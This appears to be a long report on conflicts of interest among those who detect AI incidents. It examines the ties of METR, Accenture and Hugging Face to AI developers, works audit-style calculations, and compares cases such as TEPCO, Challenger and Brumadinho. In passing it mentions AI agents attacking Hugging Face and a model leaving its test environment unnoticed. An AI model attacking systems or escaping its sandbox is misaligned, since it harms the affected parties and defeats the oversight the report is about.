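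A more detailed version of the criticism concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. The blogger Kevin Bass claims that Moskovitz's stake helps fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR's incomplete list of supporters names neither organisation.

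Even if Bass is right about the route of the money, Moskovitz's reply removes only the motive of personal gain. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares still has less to give away when their price falls. But that would affect an incident report only if the foundation cared more about the loss than about safety, and METR adjusted its work to suit the foundation. Bass offers more evidence for the financial link than for either of those steps.

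*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies. He expects the objection that donors have given away their shares and former employees have sold theirs, and replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions and that the public must be able to see evaluators as legitimate.

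He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, under which a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance, and METR may well fail it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the accountants' rules, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict. Neither critic shows that a tie changed what METR reported, so their arguments are much stronger on appearance than on independence in fact.

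METR's defenders say there is hardly any alternative. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. This explains why an evaluator might have former colleagues at a developer, but METR could still assign someone else to investigate them or ask another organisation to do it.

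The criticisms also point to different errors. A financial interest in Anthropic would make METR too lenient with the company. But several of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risks, and a detector that shares their concerns might report trivial events as alarming. METR could make both mistakes, being alarmist about AI in general but lenient towards Anthropic. An outsider could look for this by comparing how METR describes similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

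### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case shows why a list of ties should include dates. When the company disclosed the attack in July 2026, its only known tie to OpenAI was having it as a customer. Its situation has changed a great deal since then.

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences against hacking, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A victim is entitled to ask for compensation, but the request gave Hugging Face something to gain from OpenAI. It might have withheld embarrassing facts to secure the computing power, or exaggerated the damage to justify the amount.

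There is some evidence against the first possibility. Delangue made the request publicly, which makes it harder to quietly trade help for silence. Hugging Face also published its long technical timeline only two days later, though with OpenAI's help. If OpenAI provides the computing power, outsiders should ask whether the agreement restricts what Hugging Face may say about the attack.

OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users some abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. This could help Hugging Face's security team notice the next intrusion sooner, but OpenAI can also withdraw access that the team has come to rely on.

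In September Nvidia, the chipmaker, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose agents might attack Hugging Face again. A subsidiary may need its parent's lawyers to approve a public statement, and those lawyers may consider the interests of chip customers. Later disclosures are therefore likely to be slower or vaguer than the one in July. This is only a prediction, and it casts no doubt on what Hugging Face did before the sale.

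The table compares the three inventories. "None known" means no public source has documented a tie, which is weaker than a denial.

| Tie | Accenture, with Anthropic | METR, with the developers it assesses | Hugging Face, with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Anthropic pays for the evaluation | None | OpenAI was a customer in July 2026 |
| Hoped-for contracts | More evaluation work | None known | None known |
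| Ownership | None known | None known | Nvidia, a supplier to developers |
| Resale or partnership business | Joint business group, joint products, very large use of Claude | None known | None known |
| Free computing power and access | Access like an employee's | Free use of models; six staff inside Anthropic | Trusted-access programme |
| Help after an incident | None known | None known | Asked for $100 million of computing power |
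| Staff | Evaluators work beside Anthropic's employees | Former employees, friendships, a marriage, shared offices | None known |
| Funders with stakes | None known | Alleged by critics, partly disputed | None known |

### DeAngelo's formula

Accountants have a simple way to connect a tie with its effect. Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimate, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The same idea works for incidents:

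P(incident reported) = P(noticed) × P(reported, given noticed)

The share of incidents a detector notices depends on skill, tools, access and effort, while the share of those it reports depends largely on independence. Suppose two detectors each notice 80% of incidents. One has no ties and reports 90% of what it notices, while the other has a tie and reports 50%. These numbers and all others in the worked examples below are invented.

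- Untied: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Tied: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Out of 100 incidents, the untied detector reports 72 and withholds another eight that it noticed. The tied detector reports 40 and withholds another 40 that it noticed.

Outsiders who see only the number of reports cannot work out what share of incidents a detector notices and what share of those it reports. A detector that notices half of all incidents and reports 80% of those reports 40 out of 100, the same as the tied detector in the example. Better monitoring would help that detector, while the tied detector needs a stronger reason to report what it notices. Outsiders need internal records, or a second observer of the same events, to tell the two cases apart.

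The probability that an incident is reported also depends on who receives the report. A tied detector might tell the developer about 95% of the incidents it notices and the affected party about 30%, so it makes sense to calculate a separate probability for each recipient. If the formula uses only reports to the developer, the detector will look far more reliable than it is for the affected party.

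A tie can also reduce the first factor. Someone who would rather not report an incident has a reason not to look for one, because if they don't find it, they have nothing to hide. If the tied detector in the example notices only 60% of incidents because it searches less, its result falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

### When silence pays

The second factor depends partly on what the detector expects to lose. Imagine a testing firm that has noticed an incident and must decide whether to tell outsiders. It has $10 million of business with the developer and thinks that speaking up would add 30 percentage points to the risk of losing it. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the truth will come out anyway, which would cost it $20 million in lost clients and legal claims. Looking only at money, silence pays when

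chance of losing the business × value of the business > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

The left side is 0.30 × $10 million = $3 million. The right side is 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million. Silence leaves the firm $2 million better off on average.

Now suppose the chance of exposure is 20%. The right side becomes 0.20 × $20 million = $4 million, so reporting is cheaper by $1 million. The two sides are equal at 15%. The fee at stake is the same in both cases, and only the chance that someone else finds out has risen.

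Exposure is unlikely when only the detector and the developer hold records. It is more likely when a victim has its own logs or several evaluators watch the same system. Firms' estimates of the chance also change with experience. An evaluator might have put it at 5% in June 2026 and would probably have put it higher in August, after one victim's post had set off a series of disclosures.

Few people would calculate so deliberately whether to stay silent. Many report incidents because they think it is right, even when they stand to lose by it, and those who keep quiet may have persuaded themselves that the event was unimportant. The calculation also differs between individuals and their employer, since an analyst who speaks up could lose her job while the firm might lose only one client. The inequality is most useful for spotting arrangements in which a detector has much to lose by reporting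 honestly.

DeAngelo's argument about the size of auditors also applies to detectors. A firm with many clients has more to lose if it is caught hiding something, because its other clients may leave. A detector that depends on one developer therefore has more reason to stay silent, since it would lose much of its business by offending that developer and has little other business to lose if the truth comes out.

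### Calculating fee dependence

Fee dependence, the share of a detector's income that comes from one developer, can change a good deal when support in kind is included. If a testing firm has a cash income of $20 million a year and one developer pays $2.4 million of it, the firm's fee dependence is 2.4 ÷ 20 = 12% before counting support in kind.

The developer also gives the firm computing credits with a list price of $2 million. These belong in both the developer's contribution and the total, so fee dependence becomes (2.4 + 2) ÷ (20 + 2) = 4.4 ÷ 22 = 20%.

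For comparison, IESBA's international ethics code for accountants sets thresholds for how much of an audit firm's total fees come from one audit client. If the client is a public interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank, and provides more than 15% of the fees for two years in a row, the firm must decide whether having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's audit opinion would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If so, it must arrange the review. After five such years in a row, it must stop auditing the client, with a narrow exception for the public interest. For other audit clients, the threshold is 30% for five years in a row, and exceeding it also leads to an outside review.

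The hypothetical testing firm gets less than 15% of its income from the developer if it counts only cash, and more than 15% if it also counts the credits. The accountants' rule refers to fees and does not bind AI evaluators, so the comparison is only a guide. It shows how a firm could truthfully report that a modest share of its income comes from a developer while depending on that developer much more than the figure suggests.

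The result also depends on how one values the credits. If they cost the developer only $0.5 million to provide, fee dependence is 2.9 ÷ 20.5, or about 14%, which is below the threshold again. The cost of replacing them is a better guide to the detector's temptation. Ordinary computing power has a market price, but a detector that needs access to the developer's unreleased model can't buy it from anyone else. A careful disclosure would give the value of the credits and list irreplaceable access separately.

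Transluce reports that in 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations, and nothing from the companies. Its fee dependence is zero if only the companies' money counts. If employees' donations count as the developer's, its dependence on Anthropic exceeds both percentages in the accountants' rules, although one year's figures would not trigger either rule.

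Neither number is quite right. A company cannot cancel its employees' donations as it could a contract, and Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor control over what it publishes. But the donations came from the employees' personal holdings, and if those include shares in their employer, a serious incident would leave the donors with less to give. Transluce's readers can weigh this for themselves. METR does not state the value of its free tokens on its funding page, so readers of that page cannot do the same calculation.

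### Why size is not enough

Accenture would pass any test based on fee dependence. It reported revenue of about $70 billion for its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue. But that percentage leaves out the largest tie in the inventory, which is what other clients pay Accenture to install and run Claude, because that money does not come from Anthropic.

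A company-wide average can also hide dependence within the company. Two hundred million dollars is a small sum for Accenture but could be a large one for Faculty, the unit that does the work. IESBA's code addresses this problem by having audit firms consider whether one client matters too much to a single partner or office. The same question applies to the managers who decide whether to pass on an embedded evaluator's finding.

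Some ties can't sensibly be measured in money. A marriage, a friendship, the hope of a job at a developer or a contract the detector has yet to win adds nothing to its income. Small ties can also reinforce one another. An evaluator who gets free access, shares an office with the developer's staff and would like to work there may find it harder to write a critical report than one who only receives a large fee.

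### When a tie helps

Removing a tie can make detection worse if the detector also loses access. Imagine an unpaid researcher who can use only the public version of a model. She notices 30% of incidents and, having no reason to protect the developer, reports 90% of those. She therefore reports 27% of all incidents (0.3 × 0.9), compared with 40% for the tied detector in the earlier example. To match that detector, she would have to notice about 44% of incidents. Cutting the tie improves detection only if the detector keeps enough access to notice more than that.

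The researcher and the tied detector also leave out different incidents, which averages do not show. She mostly misses those that leave no public trace, while the tied detector mostly conceals those that would embarrass the developer. Together they could report more than either would alone. But if the worst incidents happen inside the company and are also the most embarrassing, she will not see them and the tied detector may not report them.

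Ties also bring expertise. Someone who has trained models knows what normal activity looks like in a developer's logs and may recognise an odd entry that an accountant would miss. A rule that excluded everyone with a past link to a developer would leave few people able to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

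A detector whose business depends on its reputation has a further reason to be honest, as DeAngelo argued about auditors with many clients. The argument depends on what the detector's customers value. Investors want auditors who find problems, but the developers who hire AI testing firms may prefer discretion. If they do, a firm known for telling outsiders about incidents could lose work to one known for keeping quiet, and reputation would encourage reporting only if the people harmed, or others who share their interests, have a say in which firm is hired.

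## Cases from other industries where a contractor or supplier knew of the danger

Only real cases can show whether a commercial tie affects a detector in the way a formula suggests it might, and few AI incidents have had a full outside investigation. In older industries, investigators looking into accidents and scandals have opened the files of contractors and suppliers, so outsiders can compare what a firm's staff knew with what they told others.

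### General Electric and the cracks in TEPCO's reactors

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hired the American engineering group General Electric (GE) to inspect and repair parts inside its nuclear reactors. TEPCO's maintenance staff were likely to dislike an inspector who found a crack. According to TEPCO's inquiry, as summarized in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), they cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and restarting the power supply. They preferred not to report a fault to the government if they thought the reactor was safe.

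GE's staff knew of unreported cracks by 1989, when they inspected the steam dryer at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The dryer removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbine. A member of the team later told the government that the dryer had cracked in six places and needed replacing, and that he had to sign a report that left the cracks out. TEPCO at first replied that its surviving inspection report listed three cracks and that it had told the government about the two that mattered. It later admitted that workers had also welded three cracks under water without leaving any record at TEPCO, and that it had ordered GE staff to revise the inspection report.

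GE's staff noticed the cracks and seem to have been fairly open with their client, TEPCO, about them. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* describes multiple reactors for which the English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks and the Japanese version did not. In 1997, GE proposed mentioning some cracks in a report, and TEPCO declined. In 1998, before government inspectors arrived to check an anonymous tip, TEPCO asked GE to remove mention of the cracks from an English report as well, so that the two versions would match. GE's staff failed by changing the written record at TEPCO's request and by not telling outsiders.

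In July 2000, an inspector who had worked for GE at Daiichi wrote to the ministry that regulated nuclear power. The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (2011) names him as Kei Sugaoka. His complaint was the first under a system for safety allegations that Japan had set up the month before, according to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004).

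The ministry called TEPCO the next day and asked it to check. It also suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information, and GE's subsidiary replied that it no longer had the documents. Officials visited the plant in September and could not confirm the allegation. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which had taken over the case, did not decide to question GE directly until October 2001.

By February 2002 GE had found the 1989 dryer report through an internal search. Before handing it to the regulator, GE asked TEPCO's permission, because it owed TEPCO confidentiality. TEPCO asked what the document was for, and agreed after 19 days. GE then told the regulator that it suspected alterations in other reports, and the list grew to 29 cases. The regulator and TEPCO announced them on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after Sugaoka's first letter.

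GE asked the company under suspicion whether it could give the evidence to the authorities. A firm that tests AI systems under a strict confidentiality clause could end up asking the developer the same question. Drug companies try to avoid the problem with agreements that settle in advance which partner reports a harmful side effect.

The regulator also gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), relying on unnamed sources, dates this to 25 December 2000, when officials sent TEPCO documents bearing his signature and records of their conversations with him. The government had been claiming that protecting his identity was a priority. According to the official chronology, Sugaoka asked for anonymity in August, but when he sent a second complaint in November, he said that officials could reveal his identity to those concerned. The ministry's own review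 committee still called it extremely inappropriate to show TEPCO his name and other personal details that were unnecessary for the investigation.

Even Sugaoka's right to complain was uncertain. TEPCO kept asking how the new system worked, and the regulator did not confirm until January 2001 that it covered people who were not the operator's employees. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan*, from a group critical of nuclear power, reports that Sugaoka had already lost his job for another reason. He therefore had less to lose than a colleague who still depended on GE, which depended on TEPCO for work.

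After the scandal, TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and in December 2002 parliament amended the nuclear laws to require operators to keep records of inspections that had previously been voluntary. By April 2003, all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were out of service for extra checks. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* reports that GE suspended four employees and claimed not to have known until late that the complaint came from one of its own people.

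Like GE, Hitachi was a contractor involved in deception at TEPCO. In October 2002 TEPCO admitted that someone had pumped compressed air into a reactor's containment during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 to make the leak rate look lower, and Hitachi acknowledged taking part. The regulator found that the cracks posed no immediate risk, so the affair is better evidence of how a contractor helps to conceal a fault than of how dangerous the fault was. Both the regulator and TEPCO found nothing improper in 13 of the 29 cases.

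### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol was the only supplier of the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Unlike GE, it was responsible for the faulty part, so it faced the self-review threat as well as the fear of losing a customer.

Thiokol's engineers had known for a year that cold weather might be a danger. In *Telecon Meeting*, Roger Boisjoly recalls inspecting the hardware from the previous coldest launch, in January 1985, and finding that hot gas had blown past the O-ring seals in a booster joint. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, the overnight forecast was 18 °F (-8 °C). The engineers persuaded the company's engineering managers to oppose any launch below 53 °F (12 °C).

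Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch the shuttle Challenger and discussed the advice with NASA in an evening teleconference. It then withdrew the advice when its managers overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice against launching at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

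So the contractor told some of its customer's staff, but they did not pass the warning on. OpenAI's leaders likewise did not know in July 2026 what an internal team had seen in May. A detector that "told the developer" may have told someone who had no power to act or who had a deadline to meet.

It is harder to say how much of the reversal was due to money. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* mentions the theory that Thiokol's senior managers worried about their bid for a new booster contract. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center similarly attributes the change to fear of losing the company's position as sole supplier. But it also points out that Boisjoly lacked firm data on temperature, and that NASA had reversed the burden of proof by asking those who feared a launch to prove it unsafe. Under those conditions, a manager with no financial stake might also have given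 way.

Habit also contributed. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, presents the Commission's account as an interpretation but acknowledges that it has dominated the discussion since. Commercial pressure probably had more effect on people who were already used to the fault.

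The Commission learned of the teleconference from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, who had opposed the launch. McDonald spoke only after the accident, when there was an official body to receive his account. On the night of the teleconference, the engineers had nobody to appeal to above their own managers and the customer's. NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly a shuttle again until September 1988.

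### TÜV SÜD and the dam at Brumadinho

In 2018 the Brazilian mining company Vale needed a declaration that a mining-waste dam near the town of Brumadinho was stable, and it paid the German inspection firm TÜV SÜD to assess the dam. *When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, reports that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after a rival firm refused to certify the dam. If so, the inspectors had particular reason to expect that they would lose the contract if they refused too.

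The BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes emails between TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil. On 13 May 2018, one employee wrote that they were finishing their study of liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly behaves like a liquid, and that "everything points that it won't pass." Two days later, an email described the results as leaving them "in a very vulnerable position."

TÜV SÜD told Vale about some of the dam's problems, and its Brazilian subsidiary had reported trouble with the drainage by March 2018, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*. When the dam failed to reach the required stability factor, the inspectors allegedly switched to a faulty method of calculation instead of refusing to sign. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations. It declared the dam stable in September 2018, and in November one of its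 employees wrote that the dam had a liquefaction problem. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

The emails quoted by the BBC show what the staff feared about the dam. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale & German auditing firm* quotes prosecutors' claim that Vale executives pressed an engineer, Makoto Namba, to sign "or risk losing the contract". Namba told the police that Vale had pressured him.

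Vale disputes this account. In a court filing described in *Brazil’s Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam*, it said the engineer was incriminating himself and argued that TÜV SÜD could be liable if it had not done the work in its contract. Vale's finance chief also claimed that senior managers had never seen an internal report of a heightened risk. TÜV SÜD maintains that its declaration described the dam's condition when it sent the document to Vale, and points to the long technical report that accompanied it.

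That last defence matters to anyone who reads a detector's findings, because an inspector can put every worry into a technical annex and still issue a one-page declaration that lets the client carry on. Each document may be accurate taken alone, but officials and people living below the dam are more likely to rely on the declaration.

The emails became public only because of the collapse and the criminal investigation that followed. In 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide. Eleven were from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, according to ECCHR, a human rights organisation. The indictment by the Minas Gerais Public Prosecutor's Office names technical consultants in Brazil and a manager in Germany. Brazil also banned dams built by the same method, which removes a hazard but does not address why an inspector might certify a hazardous dam.

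### Network Rail's contractors

Network Rail, which owns and maintains Britain's railway tracks, contracted out much of its building and repair work. British law required employers to report certain injuries to the authorities. A contractor's staff would always know when a colleague was hurt badly enough to miss several days of work, so noticing these incidents took no special skill or vigilance.

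The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry safety body, estimated that 500 to 600 reportable accidents had gone unreported between 2005 and 2010, according to RailUK. Its *Independent Review* (2011) drew on accident data, interviews with staff and contractors, and confidential reports. Some accidents went unreported because people misread the rules, but most did because staff and contractors chose not to report them, owing to real or perceived pressure and sometimes fear.

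A second article by RailUK puts the shortfall at 37% to 42%. If these are shares of all reportable accidents, about 1,400 accidents occurred and roughly 800 to 900 were recorded. *Contractors scared of reporting rail accidents* (Prior, 2011) gives a lower shortfall of 34% for injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days.

The review found an "indirect linkage" between accident figures and staff bonuses across Network Rail, and it also blamed under-reporting on changes in the company's relationships with its contractors since 2005. SHP's *Network Rail’s accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010) reports that directors had received millions of pounds in bonuses based partly on the company's safety record. According to Prior, however, the review cleared Network Rail's bosses of encouraging under-reporting to protect those bonuses.

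These findings are compatible, because managers can set a target for fewer accidents in good faith, supervisors can pass it on to contractors, and a contractor can conclude that a firm with many injuries will get less work. RSSB described the result as an unintended consequence of measures meant to improve safety. A developer could put similar pressure on its testing firm by praising a month with no reported incidents, without asking anyone to hide one.

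The first clue came when the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail recorded oddly few lost-time injuries compared with its number of major ones, according to Network Rail (2011). A sprained back is easier to hide than a broken leg, so concealment lowers the count of lost-time injuries more than the count of major ones. The union Unite had also been pressing the company with its own data, and in June 2010 Network Rail's chairman asked RSSB to investigate.

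Afterwards, auditors checked the contractors' records directly, starting with the main contractors. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk* extended the checks to subcontractors and labour suppliers. For Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013), reviewers visited six contractors to examine how they reported injuries. Aviation goes further by protecting many people who report their own mistakes.

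### Bosch and the Volkswagen emissions fraud

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. In spring 2013 a small team at West Virginia University, funded by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from diesel cars on the road and found two Volkswagen models emitting far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The team published the results in May 2014. The paid laboratories that tested cars for official approval had missed the excess emissions.

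The team's funding made it independent of Volkswagen, but its method may have mattered more. Even an honest laboratory running the official test would have got a clean result, because the software was written to pass that test. A tester without ties to the company is free to look somewhere unexpected, but that freedom doesn't ensure that it will.

Volkswagen's supplier Bosch was better placed to know of the danger, because it developed the engine control software together with Volkswagen. It also earned money by selling control units to carmakers. Fortune (2015), citing a German newspaper, reported that Bosch warned Volkswagen in a 2007 letter against possible illegal use of its software. But DW's *Bosch implicated in VW cheating* describes another letter, from March 2007, in which a Bosch employee reportedly advised Volkswagen to remove a description of what the software could do from its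 documentation. Volkswagen agreed to delete the passage from the version for American regulators. In June 2008 Bosch warned that Volkswagen could lose its American certification if the software was developed further.

A supplier could well send its client a letter of warning, which protects the supplier if the client is caught, and also use a vaguer description, which protects the client's business. If the letters are genuine, Bosch warned its client and also helped keep the authorities from finding out.

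Bosch said publicly that it made components to the carmaker's specifications, according to The Truth About Cars' *Supplier Warned VW About Illegal Device in 2007* (2015). Lawyers for car owners called it "inconceivable" that Bosch did not know about the illegal device (Fortune, 2016), but they were arguing for their clients. In 2019, German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligently failing in its duty of quality control, a much lesser charge than knowing participation. Bosch did not contest the fine, according to DW's *Bosch pays 90-million-euro fine over diesel scandal*.

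The prosecutors attributed €88 million of the fine to Bosch's economic benefit from the offence and only €2 million to a penalty. Such a fine deters little, since a firm that expects to escape detection even occasionally would come out ahead. Bosch faced a larger threat from lawsuits and other investigations, for which it had set aside €650 million by April 2016. A testing firm whose contract limits its liability might face few such lawsuits, so it would have less to lose if its silence came to light.

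### FireEye and SolarWinds

FireEye, an American security company, used network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Between March and June 2020, attackers hid malicious code in the software, and SolarWinds then distributed the infected version to customers as an update.

FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate that intruders had been in the company's network for several months before it spotted them, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) reports that he went to the US National Security Agency just before Thanksgiving.

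At that stage FireEye knew about a break-in but may not have known how the intruders got in. WGBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020) reports that the earliest trace led to the SolarWinds system, where staff could find nothing wrong. Specialists then took apart an update of more than 18,000 files and turned its programs back into millions of lines of readable code, a task most companies could not have done.

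FireEye contacted SolarWinds and law enforcement when it found the hidden code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). It told the public on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims With SUNBURST Backdoor* (2020), at least 17 days after Mandia's visit to the agency. The delay between finding the code and publishing was probably shorter.

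FireEye exposed the compromise of SolarWinds software despite being a SolarWinds customer. Because FireEye was the one paying, SolarWinds had no fee to withhold. FireEye was also a victim, so it had its own logs and had clients to protect. Naming the supplier helped FireEye's reputation, because it showed that a skilled attacker had come in through software that thousands of others trusted, and that FireEye was capable enough to discover this.

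Other SolarWinds customers said less than FireEye. Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021) reported in February that several likely victims had still not revealed whether the attackers had reached them. They too paid SolarWinds and may have suffered harm, so payment and harm cannot fully explain why FireEye spoke. Its business was probably a large part of the reason, since a security company gains customers by finding intruders, while a bank or a ministry that reports a breach only faces awkward questions.

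Senator Mark Warner concluded that the law should require notification, perhaps with some protection from liability. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022. In 2026 Hugging Face, whose customers also expect it to keep their files safe, publicly disclosed a break-in within days, but we should not expect every victim of an AI incident to do the same.

### What the six cases can and cannot support

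| Case | Who paid whom | What the partner told the other company | What it told outsiders | What brought the facts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | TEPCO paid GE | Many of the cracks | Nothing until the regulator approached GE | One inspector's complaint |
| Challenger | NASA paid Thiokol | The danger, then approval to launch | Nothing before the launch | The accident and staff testimony |
| Brumadinho | Vale paid TÜV SÜD | Some faults, then a declaration of stability | That the dam was stable | The collapse and seized emails |
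| Network Rail | Network Rail paid its contractors | Only some of the injuries | Only some of the injuries | An odd ratio and a union's data |
| Volkswagen | Volkswagen paid Bosch | Reported warnings in 2007 and 2008 | No known warning | Road tests by a university |
| SolarWinds | FireEye paid SolarWinds | The hidden code | The hidden code | FireEye's own search |

In most of these cases, the contractor or supplier gave the other company at least some warning. GE's client, NASA's booster managers, Vale and, if the letters are genuine, Volkswagen were all told something. Requiring an AI testing firm to tell only the developer is a kind of rule that would have changed little in these cases. It would help where the developer doesn't know about a problem and wants to, as seems to have been true of both Anthropic and Irregular before July 2026.

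The cases are also better evidence about reporting danger than about noticing it. Engineers and inspectors generally recognised a crack, a burnt seal or an injured colleague when they saw one, but an AI evaluator may look at a log for hours without realising that the model has left the test environment. The closest parallel here is FireEye, which had intruders in its network for months without noticing them.

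Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After a collapse, an email predicting that a dam will fail its test looks like an admission of guilt. But large engineering projects produce many worried emails, and most of the structures don't fail. Judging TÜV SÜD's staff or Thiokol's managers fairly requires knowing how often people raised similar worries and no failure followed, and inquiries into a single disaster rarely collect that information.

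Nor can the cases show how often commercial ties silence a contractor, because people remember failures and forget quiet successes. Suppose 1,000 contractors each notice a serious danger, 950 report it, and ten of the 50 silent ones end up in a public inquiry. A historian would find ten contractors that kept quiet. Now suppose that only 500 report it, and that ten of the 500 silent ones end up in an inquiry. The historian would find the same number of cases, although silence is now ten times as common. (These numbers are invented.)

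The rival firm that reportedly refused to certify the Brumadinho dam did what an inspector should do. Such refusals rarely become public, and few people would have heard of this one if the dam had held. Inquiries also miss contractors whose silence never led to an accident, so the known cases could understate either how often contractors refuse or how often they stay silent.

Of the six cases, only Network Rail has an estimated rate of underreporting. The estimate covers mostly minor injuries at one company, including some that went unreported because people misunderstood the rules. It also lacks a comparison group of contractors who did the same work without depending on Network Rail. Field experiments on paid inspectors have provided this kind of comparison by changing who pays the inspector while keeping the job the same.

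## How much payment changes what observers report

Most evidence on paid observers compares clients who chose to pay differently, and those clients may differ in other ways too. A field experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning observers to arrangements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best such experiment, which changed how some factories' pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat got their work and their pay.

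### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required the more polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertifying every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

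But the plant still chose and paid its auditor. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the old system and randomly picked the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

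- Selection: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Back-checks: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy bonus: in the second year only, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

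Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. They found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85% for the same pollutants at the same plants. The auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80% less.

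The auditors' numbers also followed a suspicious pattern. The table shows readings for particles in boiler smoke. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings just under the limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one that is within the legal limit and unlikely to draw attention. The new system made such invented readings much less common but did not eliminate them.

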